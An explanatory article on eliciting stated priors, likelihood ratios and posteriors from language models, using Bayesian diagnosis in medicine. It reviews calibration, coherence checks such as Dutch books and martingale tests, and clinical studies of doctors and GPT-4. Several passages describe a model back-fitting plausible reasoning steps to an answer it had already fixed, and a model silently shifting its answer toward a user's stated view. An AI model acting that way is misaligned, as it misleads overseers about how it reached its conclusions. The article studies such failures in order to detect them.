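# Asking AI models to state priors and likelihood ratios: does it expose miscalibrated reasoning?

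## Priors, likelihood ratios and how a model is asked for them

A stated update is a probability judgement that a language model writes out in three parts: how likely a claim was before some piece of evidence, how strongly the evidence bears on it, and how likely the claim is now. The format comes from evidence-based medicine, a movement to base clinical decisions on published research. It teaches diagnosis in three steps, which *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio* (Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues, 2016) lists as pretest probability, likelihood ratio and post-test probability. Statisticians call the pretest probability the prior and the post-test probability the posterior.

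Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce diagnoses, forecasts and risk estimates, often as a single number. An overseer (a person or program that checks the model's work) can do little with a single number except accept or reject it. Asking the model for its steps might help, provided they at least partly reflect how it reached its answer.

### One case in full

Suppose that 10% of the patients who come to a clinic with certain symptoms have a particular disease. A test for it has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it is positive in 90% of people with the disease. Its specificity is 85%, meaning that it is negative in 85% of people without the disease and falsely positive in the other 15%. If one of these patients tests positive, how likely is the patient to have the disease?

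The simplest way to find out is to count 1,000 such patients.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease | 135 | 765 | 900 |

Of the 225 people who test positive, 90 (40%) have the disease. This share is well below 90% because healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so more healthy patients test positive (15% of 900) than sick ones (90% of 100). Of the 775 who test negative, 10 (1.3%) have the disease.

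Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table. In its probability form, the posterior is the probability of being sick and testing positive, divided by the probability of testing positive at all:

P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.225 = 40%

The odds form is easier to do by hand. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive result here that is 90% / 15% = 6. Then:

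posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 2/5, or 40%. For a negative result the likelihood ratio is 10% / 85%, about 0.12, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 77, the same 1.3% as before. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Mandell, in *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*, counts a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a diagnosis and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it, so this test is useful but not decisive in either direction.

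The odds form also separates the prior, which concerns the patient, from the likelihood ratio, which concerns the evidence, while the probability form mixes them together. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* contains a case with the same ratio of 6 but a prior of 45%, which gives a posterior of 83%.

When there are several pieces of evidence, the posterior from one becomes the prior for the next, and the likelihood ratios multiply. This works only if the pieces are independent once the true diagnosis is fixed. In the heart-failure figures that Soltani and colleagues collected, a history of edema (swelling) has a ratio of 2.1, and swollen legs on examination have a ratio of 2.3. Multiplying them gives 4.8, but this largely counts the same swelling twice.

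A single likelihood ratio can also look more precise than it is. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) describes what the medical literature recommends when a test's error rates aren't known exactly, which is to apply Bayes' rule to every admissible pair of rates and report the whole range of results. If sensitivity in the worked case could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and specificity from 75% to 90%, the probability of disease after a positive result would be between 26% and 51%. If the range of error rates is wide enough to include a worthless test, the original 10% remains a possible answer whether the result is positive or negative.

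### The nomogram and the treatment threshold

*Nomogram for Bayes's theorem* (Fagan, 1975), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave doctors a chart, or nomogram, that let them skip the arithmetic. It has three vertical scales, with the prior on the left, the likelihood ratio in the middle and the posterior on the right. A straight line from a prior of 10% through a likelihood ratio of 6 meets the right-hand scale at 40%. This works because taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and the scales are spaced so that a straight line performs that addition. Abushouk (2016) writes in *Evolution of Fagan's Nomogram* that such charts fell out of use when pocket calculators arrived and came back with evidence-based medicine. Reading a value off a chart is imprecise, but Mandell notes that the prior is often an estimate anyway, so the extra decimals of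 a calculation usually mislead.

*Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods* (Brush, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that practising clinicians rarely work out probabilities explicitly. They still have to decide whether to treat. How good their estimates are is a question for the clinical studies.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced the therapeutic threshold in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, define it as the probability of disease at which a clinician with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. If treating a sick patient does an amount of good B and treating a healthy patient does an amount of harm H, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians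 decide to treat*, give the example of a benefit nine times the harm, which puts the threshold at 10%. Thresholds vary a great deal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

The threshold also shows when a test can't change the treatment decision. In the MSD Manual's *Fagan Nomogram Used to Determine Need to Test*, doctors treat a suspected heart attack once its probability passes 25%, and the available scan has a positive likelihood ratio of 2. A patient who starts below about 14% stays under the threshold even if the scan is positive.

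### What the written steps could reveal

Suppose a model gets the clinic case and answers "86%". That is badly wrong. If benefit and harm are equal, so that the threshold is 50%, the error also changes the decision from not treating the patient to treating. An overseer who sees only the 86% can't tell that the model made an error, or what the error was.

If the model writes "prior 50%, likelihood ratio 6, posterior 86%", the overseer can easily see that it ignored the 10% base rate and started from even odds. The ratio and the multiplication are correct, so the overseer can put in the right prior and get 40% without querying the model again.

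The model could have reached the same 86% in other ways. It could have combined a prior of 10% with a likelihood ratio of 54, which overrates the test by a factor of nine. Or it could have stated a prior of 10% and a ratio of 6 and still concluded 86%, an arithmetic error that a calculator would fix. A reader who sees only the final answer can't tell these errors apart.

This potential benefit depends on the large assumption that the model did not start with 86% and then generate a prior and a ratio to match.

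### Getting the numbers out of a model

Much of the research on model confidence is about how likely the model's own answer is to be correct, which is a slightly different question from the doctor's. But the three main techniques used in that research also apply to priors and likelihoods.

The most direct method is to have the model state the probability, in figures or in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a ladder of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a band of ten percentage points. This works with any chatbot and costs almost nothing. However, the number depends partly on how the question is phrased. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, 0 to 10) and the key word ("probability", "certainty", "confidence"), among other things. The robustness score was 0.913, compared with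 0.986 when only the request for the answer was reworded. Even small changes in a stated probability can have a large effect on a likelihood ratio. If the stated false-alarm rate falls from 15% to 10%, the likelihood ratio rises from 6 to 9 and the posterior from 40% to 50%.

Researchers can also read the probability from the model instead of asking for it. A language model generates text by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. In the P(True) method, the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares this method with stated confidence. The method requires access to the output layer and leaves no written reasoning to inspect. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) add in *CALIBER* that token probabilities describe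 the next token, not whether the answer is right.

One can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count the answers. If it says yes seven times out of ten, the estimate is 70%. This takes ten queries to get one number. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried a shortcut in *BASIL*, a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to move toward the user's opinion further than the evidence warrants). They asked the model how many times out of ten it would give a certain answer.

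For a stated update, a prompt for the clinic case might run like this:

> At this clinic, 10% of patients with these symptoms have the disease. The test is positive in 90% of patients who have it and in 15% of those who do not. This patient has tested positive. Write one number for each line, in order, and do not go back to change a line.
>
> 1. The probability of disease before the test result.
> 2. The probability of a positive result if the patient has the disease.
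> 3. The probability of a positive result if the patient does not.
> 4. Line 2 divided by line 3.
> 5. The probability of disease now.

Here the prompt supplies every input. Real questions seldom do, so the model has to estimate them itself. Atwell and colleagues asked models, for instance, how likely a half-finished negotiation was to end in a deal (the prior), and how likely a deal was given some new fact (the posterior). They also asked how likely the new fact was if the deal went through, and how likely if it did not (the two likelihoods). The models had to answer with only a number. The researchers then used the prior and likelihoods to calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and compared it with the model's stated posterior.

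When a model answers every question in one chat, it can use its earlier numbers to make the last one fit. It cannot do this when each question gets a fresh chat, so fresh chats are a better test of whether the model gives stable probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tried both in *From Prompts to Posteriors* and found far fewer contradictions within one chat than across separate ones. An overseer who wants a readable record will probably still prefer the single chat.

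When the model is asked also matters. Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence before reasoning and confidence after answering are different quantities. A model that solves a certain kind of problem six times in ten should state 60% before it starts, but 95% or 10% may be the right figure once it has produced a particular solution. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after the answer was usually better calibrated than confidence stated before reasoning, by a modest margin that was widest in mathematics. A prior, however, should be stated before the model sees the evidence, and the sample prompt reveals the positive test result before the model writes line 1. A more careful version would withhold the result until the model has written the first four lines.

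### Calibration, coherence and faithfulness

An overseer can check whether a model's stated priors and likelihood ratios are accurate, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether they reflect the model's internal reasoning. A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. If it gives 70% to a hundred claims, about seventy of them should turn out true. Measuring calibration tells an overseer how far to trust a figure of 70%, but it requires past cases with known outcomes. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Finlay and colleagues warn that a useless model can score well on this measure. A model that attaches 70% to every answer, and gets 70% of them right, has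 an error of zero, but its stated confidence gives no clue which answers are wrong.

The Brier score, which is harder to game, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21. One that gives 90% to the seventy right answers and 20% to the thirty wrong ones is less well calibrated but scores 0.019 and is far more useful. The method of asking can also change the score considerably. Among the mostly small models in *BASIL*, priors stated as a percentage scored 0.30, the "how many times out of ten" question scored 0.44, and asking for the percentage five times scored 0.27. All three are worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to everything would have scored.

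Probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another. Filbry and colleagues give a minimal example of incoherence, in which two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Anyone who treated those as fair prices and bought a one-dollar bet on each would pay $1.10 to get back $1. An overseer can check coherence without waiting for outcomes, and so learn whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of seven frontier models, provides some evidence that persistent incoherence is also a sign of error relative to the truth. But a coherent answer may still be wrong, as "Prior 50%, likelihood ratio 6, posterior 86%" is.

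Faithfulness is agreement between a model's stated reasoning and what led to its answer. Suppose a user mentions in passing that a colleague put the chance in the clinic case at 40%, and the model writes "prior 10%, likelihood ratio 6, posterior 40%". If the user says 70% instead, the model writes a prior of 28% and the same ratio, which gives 70%. Both records are coherent, and the first is even correct, but the remark determined the answer and neither record mentions it. To find out whether correcting the stated steps would correct the answer, an overseer has to change the inputs or look inside the model, because reading the record more closely won't show this. A faithful record can also be incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

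Atwell and colleagues treat a model's stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments", without taking a position on its inner states. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70%, then raises it to 95% after being told only that the user believes the claim, they count the increase as sycophantic.

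## What a stated update can show in theory

Bayes' rule ties the parts of a stated update together, so anyone who has the prior and the posterior can calculate how strong the evidence must have been:

implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

Suppose a model, given the clinic case, states a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 6 and a posterior of 85%. Its prior odds are 1 to 9 and its posterior odds are 85 to 15, or about 5.7, so its update implies a likelihood ratio of 51. That is 8.5 times the ratio it stated, and nothing in the stated update explains the difference.

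When there are several pieces of evidence, it is easier to work in logarithms:

residual = log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) − sum of log(likelihood ratios)

A residual of zero means that the stated conclusion follows from the stated steps. In base 2 the residual here is about 3.1, so the odds doubled about three more times than the evidence justifies. The check needs a tolerance for rounding. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, an answer of 40% could mean anything from 37.5% to 42.5%, which puts the implied ratio between 5.4 and 6.7. Rounding matters much more near certainty, where 99% and 99.9% are less than one percentage point apart but their odds differ by a factor of about ten.

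A large residual may come from evidence in the patient's notes that the model used but didn't list, such as a family history of the disease, rather than from a mistake. The overseer can ask what the evidence was and judge whether it could plausibly account for the 8.5.

### Working backwards from the answer

This check is seriously limited because some likelihood ratio will reconcile any prior with any posterior, provided both are strictly between 0 and 100%. The formula above gives that ratio. A model whose answer is already fixed at 85% can write "prior 10%, ratio 51" or "prior 50%, ratio 5.7", and the residual is zero either way.

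Economists had the same problem when they tried to test whether people follow Bayes' rule. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) imagines an observer with unrealistically good data, who knows people's exact prior and how their posteriors are distributed across a large population, but not what evidence they saw or expected to see. In one example, everyone starts at 50% on some claim, then a quarter of them move to 80% and the rest become certain. Bayesians could all become more confident like this, even though it looks like bias, if they had expected, with a probability of about 44%, other evidence that would have refuted the claim and that never turned up. When there are finitely many possibilities, this observer can rule out essentially nothing except a reasoner who gave something zero probability and later came to believe it.

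Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, call this result "anything goes". They also explain that Bayes' rule makes predictions that can be tested if we restrict what subjects can assume about the evidence. Molavi describes one such restriction, in which the observer can ask people about every event in their model of the world, including how likely each piece of evidence is. The prior then determines which posteriors are possible.

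An overseer can ask a language model for the prior and both likelihoods before revealing the test result. Suppose the model gives a prior of 10%, and puts the chance of a positive result at 90% if the hypothesis is true and 15% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hypothesis should then be 40% after a positive result and 1.3% after a negative one. The model can still answer 85% after a positive result, but the overseer will be able to see that this doesn't match its earlier numbers.

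Asking for the parts in separate chats has a similar effect, but a mismatch between chats may just be noise. An overseer would have to ask each question several times to find out how much the answers vary by chance.

The remaining safeguard is to check the stated numbers against outside data. A ratio of 51 requires a false-positive rate below 2%, since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, but the clinic's test has a rate of 15%. "Prior 50%, ratio 5.7" is harder to catch because 5.7 is close to the true ratio of 6, so only the clinic's base rate of 10% shows that the prior is wrong. For many questions, such as how often a particular kind of negotiation ends in a deal, nobody has such data, and the overseer has to rely on the order and separation of the questions put to the model.

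### Counting the same evidence twice

A model can also report and multiply every likelihood ratio correctly and still be far off if the findings are not independent given the diagnosis. Suppose a patient in the clinic has two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. If they are independent given the diagnosis, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 36 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

But suppose the findings tend to occur together. Each is present in 90% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones, as before. Among patients who have the first finding, however, 96% of the sick and 80% of the healthy also have the second. Once the first is known, the second has a ratio of only 96 / 80 = 1.2. The combined ratio is then 7.2, which gives a probability of about 44%. Counting 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, gives the same answers:

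| | Sick, with both findings | Healthy, with both findings | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings independent | 81 | about 20 | 80% |
| Second finding worth 1.2 | about 86 | 108 | 44% |

The residual check can't detect when a model treats overlapping evidence as independent, because "prior 10%, ratios 6 and 6, posterior 80%" is correct arithmetic. The overseer has to ask how common the second finding is among healthy patients who already have the first. The error also grows with the amount of text a model reads. If three doctors' notes mention the same positive scan, which has a ratio of 6, and the model counts each note as new evidence, it will move from a 10% prior to 96% instead of the correct 40%.

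### Checks that need no outcomes

The residual compares numbers within one update. An overseer can ask about related events too, and check whether all the answers fit together.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave 40.00% to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the adjacent range, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined, although the parts sum to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each part and sells a third of a unit on the whole makes a certain profit of about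 1.1 cents per dollar. Moving each of the three numbers by about 1.1 percentage points would make them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. Asking about more events can raise the measure but never lower it, so a low score on a few questions is weak evidence of coherence.

Simpler checks use one probability identity at a time. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, use cases where exactly one of three labels applies. They ask the model about each label X in several ways ("Is it X?", "Is it not X?", "Is it one of the other two?") and also have it choose among all three. The answers to "Is it not X?" and "Is it one of the other two?" should agree, because both questions describe the same event.

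Some probability identities are easier to satisfy than others. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, use several, including P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies this one, because the two additions cancel the two subtractions, but it fails P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0, because the left side equals 50%.

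The most useful identity for checking updates is the law of total probability, which says that positive results among the sick and the healthy must add up to all positive results. In the clinic, that is 9% plus 13.5%, or 22.5% of patients. A model that states the prior and both likelihoods, and then says that half of such patients will test positive, has contradicted itself. The same law makes the prior a weighted average of the possible posteriors. In the clinic, the 22.5% of patients who test positive have a 40% chance of being sick, and the 77.5% who test negative have a 1.3% chance, which averages out at 10%. Van Fraassen and Halpern (2017), in *Updating Probability*, propose this averaging condition as a minimum for any sensible way of updating, including ways that don't follow Bayes' rule. The overseer can use it as a quick test. If a model gives a prior of 10%, and posteriors of 40%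 after a positive result and 15% after a negative one, its numbers are inconsistent, because both posteriors are higher than the prior.

Dutch books work across time as well. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts, the philosopher David Lewis proved that a reasoner who updates by any rule other than Bayes' is open to one in certain learning situations. Suppose a model says in advance that a positive result would put the disease at 40%, but a bookmaker knows that it will really say 85%. The bookmaker makes up to three bets with it:

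- Before the test, the bookmaker pays the model 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the patient has the disease. If the test is negative, the model refunds the 40 cents.
- Also before the test, the model pays about 10 cents for a bet that pays 45 cents if the result is positive. At a probability of 22.5%, that is a fair price.
- If the result is positive, the model pays 85 cents for a $1 bet on the disease.

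If the result is negative, the model has lost its 10 cents. If it is positive, the model wins 45 cents on the result but loses 45 cents by buying back for 85 cents what it sold for 40. These cancel, so it is again down 10 cents. Talbott (2001) works through another case, with a sure loss of two cents.

Philosophers dispute how much such arguments prove. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that they also support the reflection principle, which roughly requires reasoners to adopt now the opinion they expect to hold later, and that this principle has many convincing counterexamples. For example, people who expect to be drunk and overconfident tonight shouldn't adopt that confidence this afternoon. An overseer probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if a model's stated probability was 40% in advance and 85% afterwards, its conclusion is unexplained whether or not the model is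 irrational.

### Predictable updates

The averaging condition leads to a test that needs no stated likelihoods. If a reasoner's prior is the average of the posteriors it expects, its expected change of opinion is zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property. A coherent reasoner may still know which direction its next update will probably go. In the clinic case, 77.5% of updates go down, but the drops are about 9 points and the rarer rises are 30 points, so they cancel out on average. The common saying that "you can't predict the direction of your next update" is therefore slightly too strong.

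He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a regression. A second model reads the beginning and end of the first model's reasoning on many questions, and assigns a probability to the opinion expressed at each point. The researchers then fit a line:

change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

If the martingale property holds, β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ means that the model tends to become more confident in claims it already favoured, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment and found to be widespread. With a β₁ of 0.1, two claims that start 30 points apart would end 33 points apart. β₁ doesn't capture every violation. If reasoning raised every probability by ten points, β₁ would still be zero, and the problem would appear only in β₀.

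Molavi points out that a reasoner can also fail the martingale test while following Bayes' rule, if it has wrong expectations about what evidence will arrive. An overseer can cause this by accident, for example by choosing only patients with positive results as test cases. Every update will then go up, and the model will seem biased even if it handles each case correctly. The test is fair only when the cases are a representative sample and the model has accurate information about how they arose.

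*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) points out that language models can satisfy the martingale property only approximately, because nothing in their architecture enforces it. The paper therefore works out how large a violation to accept before rejecting the hypothesis that a model is Bayesian.

Another check is to give the model two pieces of evidence together in one chat and one after the other in another. The final probability should be the same in both. In *Divisible Updating*, Cripps shows that rules with this property need not be Bayesian, and may overreact or underreact to evidence. For example, a model that squared every likelihood ratio would give the clinic's test a ratio of 36 instead of 6, yet it would get the same answer however the evidence was divided. Cripps also proves that such a rule must be Bayesian if it has the martingale property, meaning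 that its expected posterior equals its prior. The model that squares its ratios lacks this property, because its posteriors would average about 18% from a prior of 10%.

### Can a language model be coherent at all?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text prevents them from passing such tests in general. A model asked for a probability outputs a number that is likely to come next in the text, which Goldstein shows is different from the model's average opinion.

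Suppose two claims, A and B, can't both be true. Suppose also that the model gives some weight to each of three views of how likely they are, and that its token probabilities match those weights.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

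Each view is coherent. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, as in view 1. For "A or B", however, its answer is 30%, because views 2 and 3 both give that figure and together have more weight than view 1. The model therefore rates "A or B" as less likely than B alone. If it bet at these probabilities, it would pay $30 for a $100 bet on A and $40 for a $100 bet on B, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel in every case, and the model loses $40. Picking answers at random in proportion to their weights is worse, since the model may then give different answers to the same question.

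The argument is valid, but "never" depends on two assumptions that Goldstein states. The token probabilities must respect the logical relations between questions, and the model must be quite unsure which number to write. If view 1 had more than half of the weight, the model would give that view's answer every time and its outputs would be coherent. Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty, because the text that models learn from is varied and developers penalise extreme predictions. This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a model that predicts the next token can still be almost certain how "2 + 2 =" continues, and one that first calculates the weighted average in its written reasoning could be just as certain of 21%. Goldstein mentions a version of this possibility, in which the averaging happens inside the model, but thinks that the architecture rules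 it out.

An overseer can also do the averaging, by asking the model the same questions in many fresh chats. For the model in the table, the mean answers would be 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. This takes many queries, but Goldstein says a rational person with the same uncertainty would also average.

Goldstein accepts that the problem can disappear within a single chat. A capable model that has written 30% for A and 40% for B will then write 70% for "A or B". Filbry and colleagues found fewer contradictions within one chat, which fits this. But the model's answers then depend on which question came first. If the overseer had started with "A or B", the model would have said 30% and then had to give A and B probabilities that add up to 30%. So a single chat removes the contradictions but also makes back-fitting easier.

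Another objection is that Goldstein should look for a model's opinions in its token probabilities. *Are language models rational?* (2024) derives degrees of belief from these probabilities and argues that models tuned for truthfulness ought to keep those beliefs coherent, as people ought to. Goldstein answers that such internal quantities aren't beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce actions. This dispute matters less for stated updates, because the overseer works with the written numbers. Coherent numbers inside the model would help little if the written ones conflicted. How often and how badly they conflict is an empirical question that Goldstein's proof doesn't settle.

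### Coherent and wrong

A model that passes all these tests may still make inaccurate forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster will be wrong every day, but no one can make a Dutch book against them.

The mathematical link between coherence and accuracy is limited. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Take again the two rival outcomes with stated probabilities of 60% and 50%. Changing these to 55% and 45% reduces the sum of squared errors whichever outcome occurs, from 0.41 to 0.405 if it is the first and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is the second. But the gain is tiny. If the second outcome was nearly certain all along, the repaired forecast is still bad, and changing the numbers to 90% and 10%, which are also coherent,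 would make it much worse.

### When a single number is too precise

All of this assumes that the model can give one figure for each step, but often the evidence doesn't justify a single figure. If the clinic kept poor records, the prior might be anywhere from 5% to 20%. With a likelihood ratio of 6, the posterior is then between 24% and 60%. A model that must write one number may pick 10% and report 40%, which hides that a treatment threshold of 50% lies inside the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes growing interest, in fields from statistics to economics, in models of belief that depart from the standard single-number approach.

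Evidence can widen a range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be, which may surprise an overseer. Statisticians call this dilation. Obradović and Ziegler quote an extreme example, in which a doctor puts the chance of a fatal disease at one half and orders a blood test. Whatever the result, the doctor's estimate will widen to the whole range from 0 to 1. This could happen if the doctor had no idea whether what the test detects is associated with the disease or with its absence.

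Milder cases are easier to imagine. Suppose the clinic's test has a sensitivity somewhere between 50% and 90%, and a specificity between 50% and 85%. At the bottom of both ranges, it is no better than a coin toss. A patient who starts at exactly 10% ends up between 10% and 40% after a positive result, and between 1.3% and 10% after a negative one. Obradović and Ziegler show that a test has this effect, whatever the prior, whenever its possible error rates include one pair that makes it worthless and another that doesn't. They also find that this can happen with tests that clinics use. An influential early study of chest scans for COVID-19 reported a sensitivity of 96.5%, but measured it against another imperfect test, and its data are consistent with dilation.

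Dilation is controversial, and some economists have proposed updating rules that prevent it. But if an overseer accepts ranges and the usual rule for updating them, a model whose range widens after seeing evidence may have updated correctly. Penalising it would teach it to state falsely precise ranges. Accepting ranges weakens the residual check, however. With a prior of 5% to 20% and a likelihood ratio of 3 to 12, any posterior from 14% to 75% is consistent with the stated steps, though 85% is still too high.

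## Clinical studies of doctors and models estimating probabilities

Evidence-based medicine has asked doctors to reason from priors and likelihood ratios for decades, but studies show that people do this badly on textbook problems. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies. In 13 of them, participants had to work out the probability of disease from a prior and a test's error rates, and the share who got it right ranged from 0% to 61%. Most people overestimated the probability after a positive result. In one study, 56% of participants raised their estimate after a negative result, when they should have lowered it.

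In five studies, people gave more accurate answers when problems used counts, such as 90 of 100 sick patients testing positive, instead of percentages.

Three studies found that likelihood ratios improved estimates, and three found no improvement or worse answers. Unfamiliarity may partly explain these mixed results, since in one study 76% of health professionals could define sensitivity but only 17% could define a positive likelihood ratio. Hardly any doctors seem to use likelihood ratios in practice. In one set of interviews, 82% of doctors said they used sensitivity and specificity, 58% did so when they interpreted results, and fewer than 1% used likelihood ratios.

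### Where doctors' estimates go wrong

Textbook problems supply the prior, but doctors have to estimate it for real patients. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. One case was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. The median estimate for pneumonia was 80% before an X-ray and 95% after a positive one. An expert panel used the published literature to estimate 25–42% before and 46–65% after. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, also found overestimates in all six of its scenarios.

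Morgan and colleagues also calculated each practitioner's implied likelihood ratio. For a urine culture, the median was 9.0, the same as the panel's. Yet the median probability of a urinary infection after a positive culture was 80%, when it should have been at most 8.3%. The error came from the prior, which practitioners put at 20% and the panel at no more than 1%. Practitioners greatly overrated the exercise stress test for heart disease, with a median implied ratio of 21 when the evidence supports only 2.0 to 2.7.

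These errors need different remedies, and no one could identify them from the final estimates of 80% and 70% alone. This is good evidence that asking for the steps can be useful, at least with people. But individual answers varied widely around the medians. Among senior doctors, the middle half of the implied ratios for a urine culture ran from 3 to 147.

The overestimates also affect treatment. After a positive stress test, 78% of practitioners would have treated the patient for heart disease, although the panel put its probability at 11% or less.

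### Should doctors have to do the calculation?

One participant in that survey objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". Morgan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 10% of practitioners went beyond recognising patterns to reason about probabilities.

A randomized trial by Brush and colleagues tested whether teaching helps medical students estimate probabilities. Sixty-one students completed it. One group watched an 18-minute video about base rates, likelihood ratios and how to adjust a starting estimate. Another worked through 27 cases with feedback on the most likely diagnosis, and a control group read briefly about the same diseases. At least a day later, all the students estimated probabilities before and after a test result in 16 written cases, plus four fillers. The researchers calculated how far Bayes' rule would have moved each student's own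 prior and compared that with how far the student moved it.

| Group | Average gap, all cases | Average gap, a disease not in the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Video on concepts | 0.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Repeated examples | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Control | 4.3 points | 7.9 points |

A positive gap means that students adjusted their estimates too little. The video group did best, but the benefit was small, and the average gap of 0.4 understates the group's errors because overreactions cancel underreactions. The gap was about 1.5 points when the researchers analysed positive and negative results separately. The video group was also the only one to see the tests' error rates and likelihood ratios next to the questions, so some of its advantage may come from better information. Because the calculation starts from the student's own prior, the trial measured coherence rather than accuracy,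 and a student with a wildly wrong prior could still get a perfect score.

The control group also did surprisingly well compared with the doctors in Whiting and colleagues' review. Brush and colleagues suggest that the familiar failures came partly from unrepresentative problems, which involved diseases so rare that most positive results are false. They cite research in which experienced clinicians revised their estimates reasonably well without necessarily knowing the terms. If so, requiring doctors to do the arithmetic would take up their time for little gain.

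Good intuition about a test doesn't correct a bad prior, but a stated prior is easy to compare with data. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* reports that 25 intensive care doctors overestimated the prevalence of a fungal pneumonia in patients with weakened immune systems by a median of 16 percentage points. After they saw the study's results, the overestimate was 2 points. There therefore seems to be more reason to make doctors state their priors than to make them multiply prior odds by likelihood ratios. A language model can do both quickly, but it may state numbers that it didn't use to reach its answer.

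### Models on the same cases

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, Morgan and colleagues' five cases, one of them purely hypothetical, 100 times each. GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results in every case. Part of this advantage came from GPT-4's more consistent answers. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median prior of 26% was further from the truth than the clinicians' 20%, but its average error was smaller (26 points against 32) because the clinicians' answers varied so much.

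After positive test results, GPT-4 estimated the probability of disease more accurately than clinicians in two cases, about as accurately in two and less accurately in one. It was more accurate in the hypothetical case, which supplies every number: 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects all of them but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. The clinicians' median estimate of the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%, while GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%.

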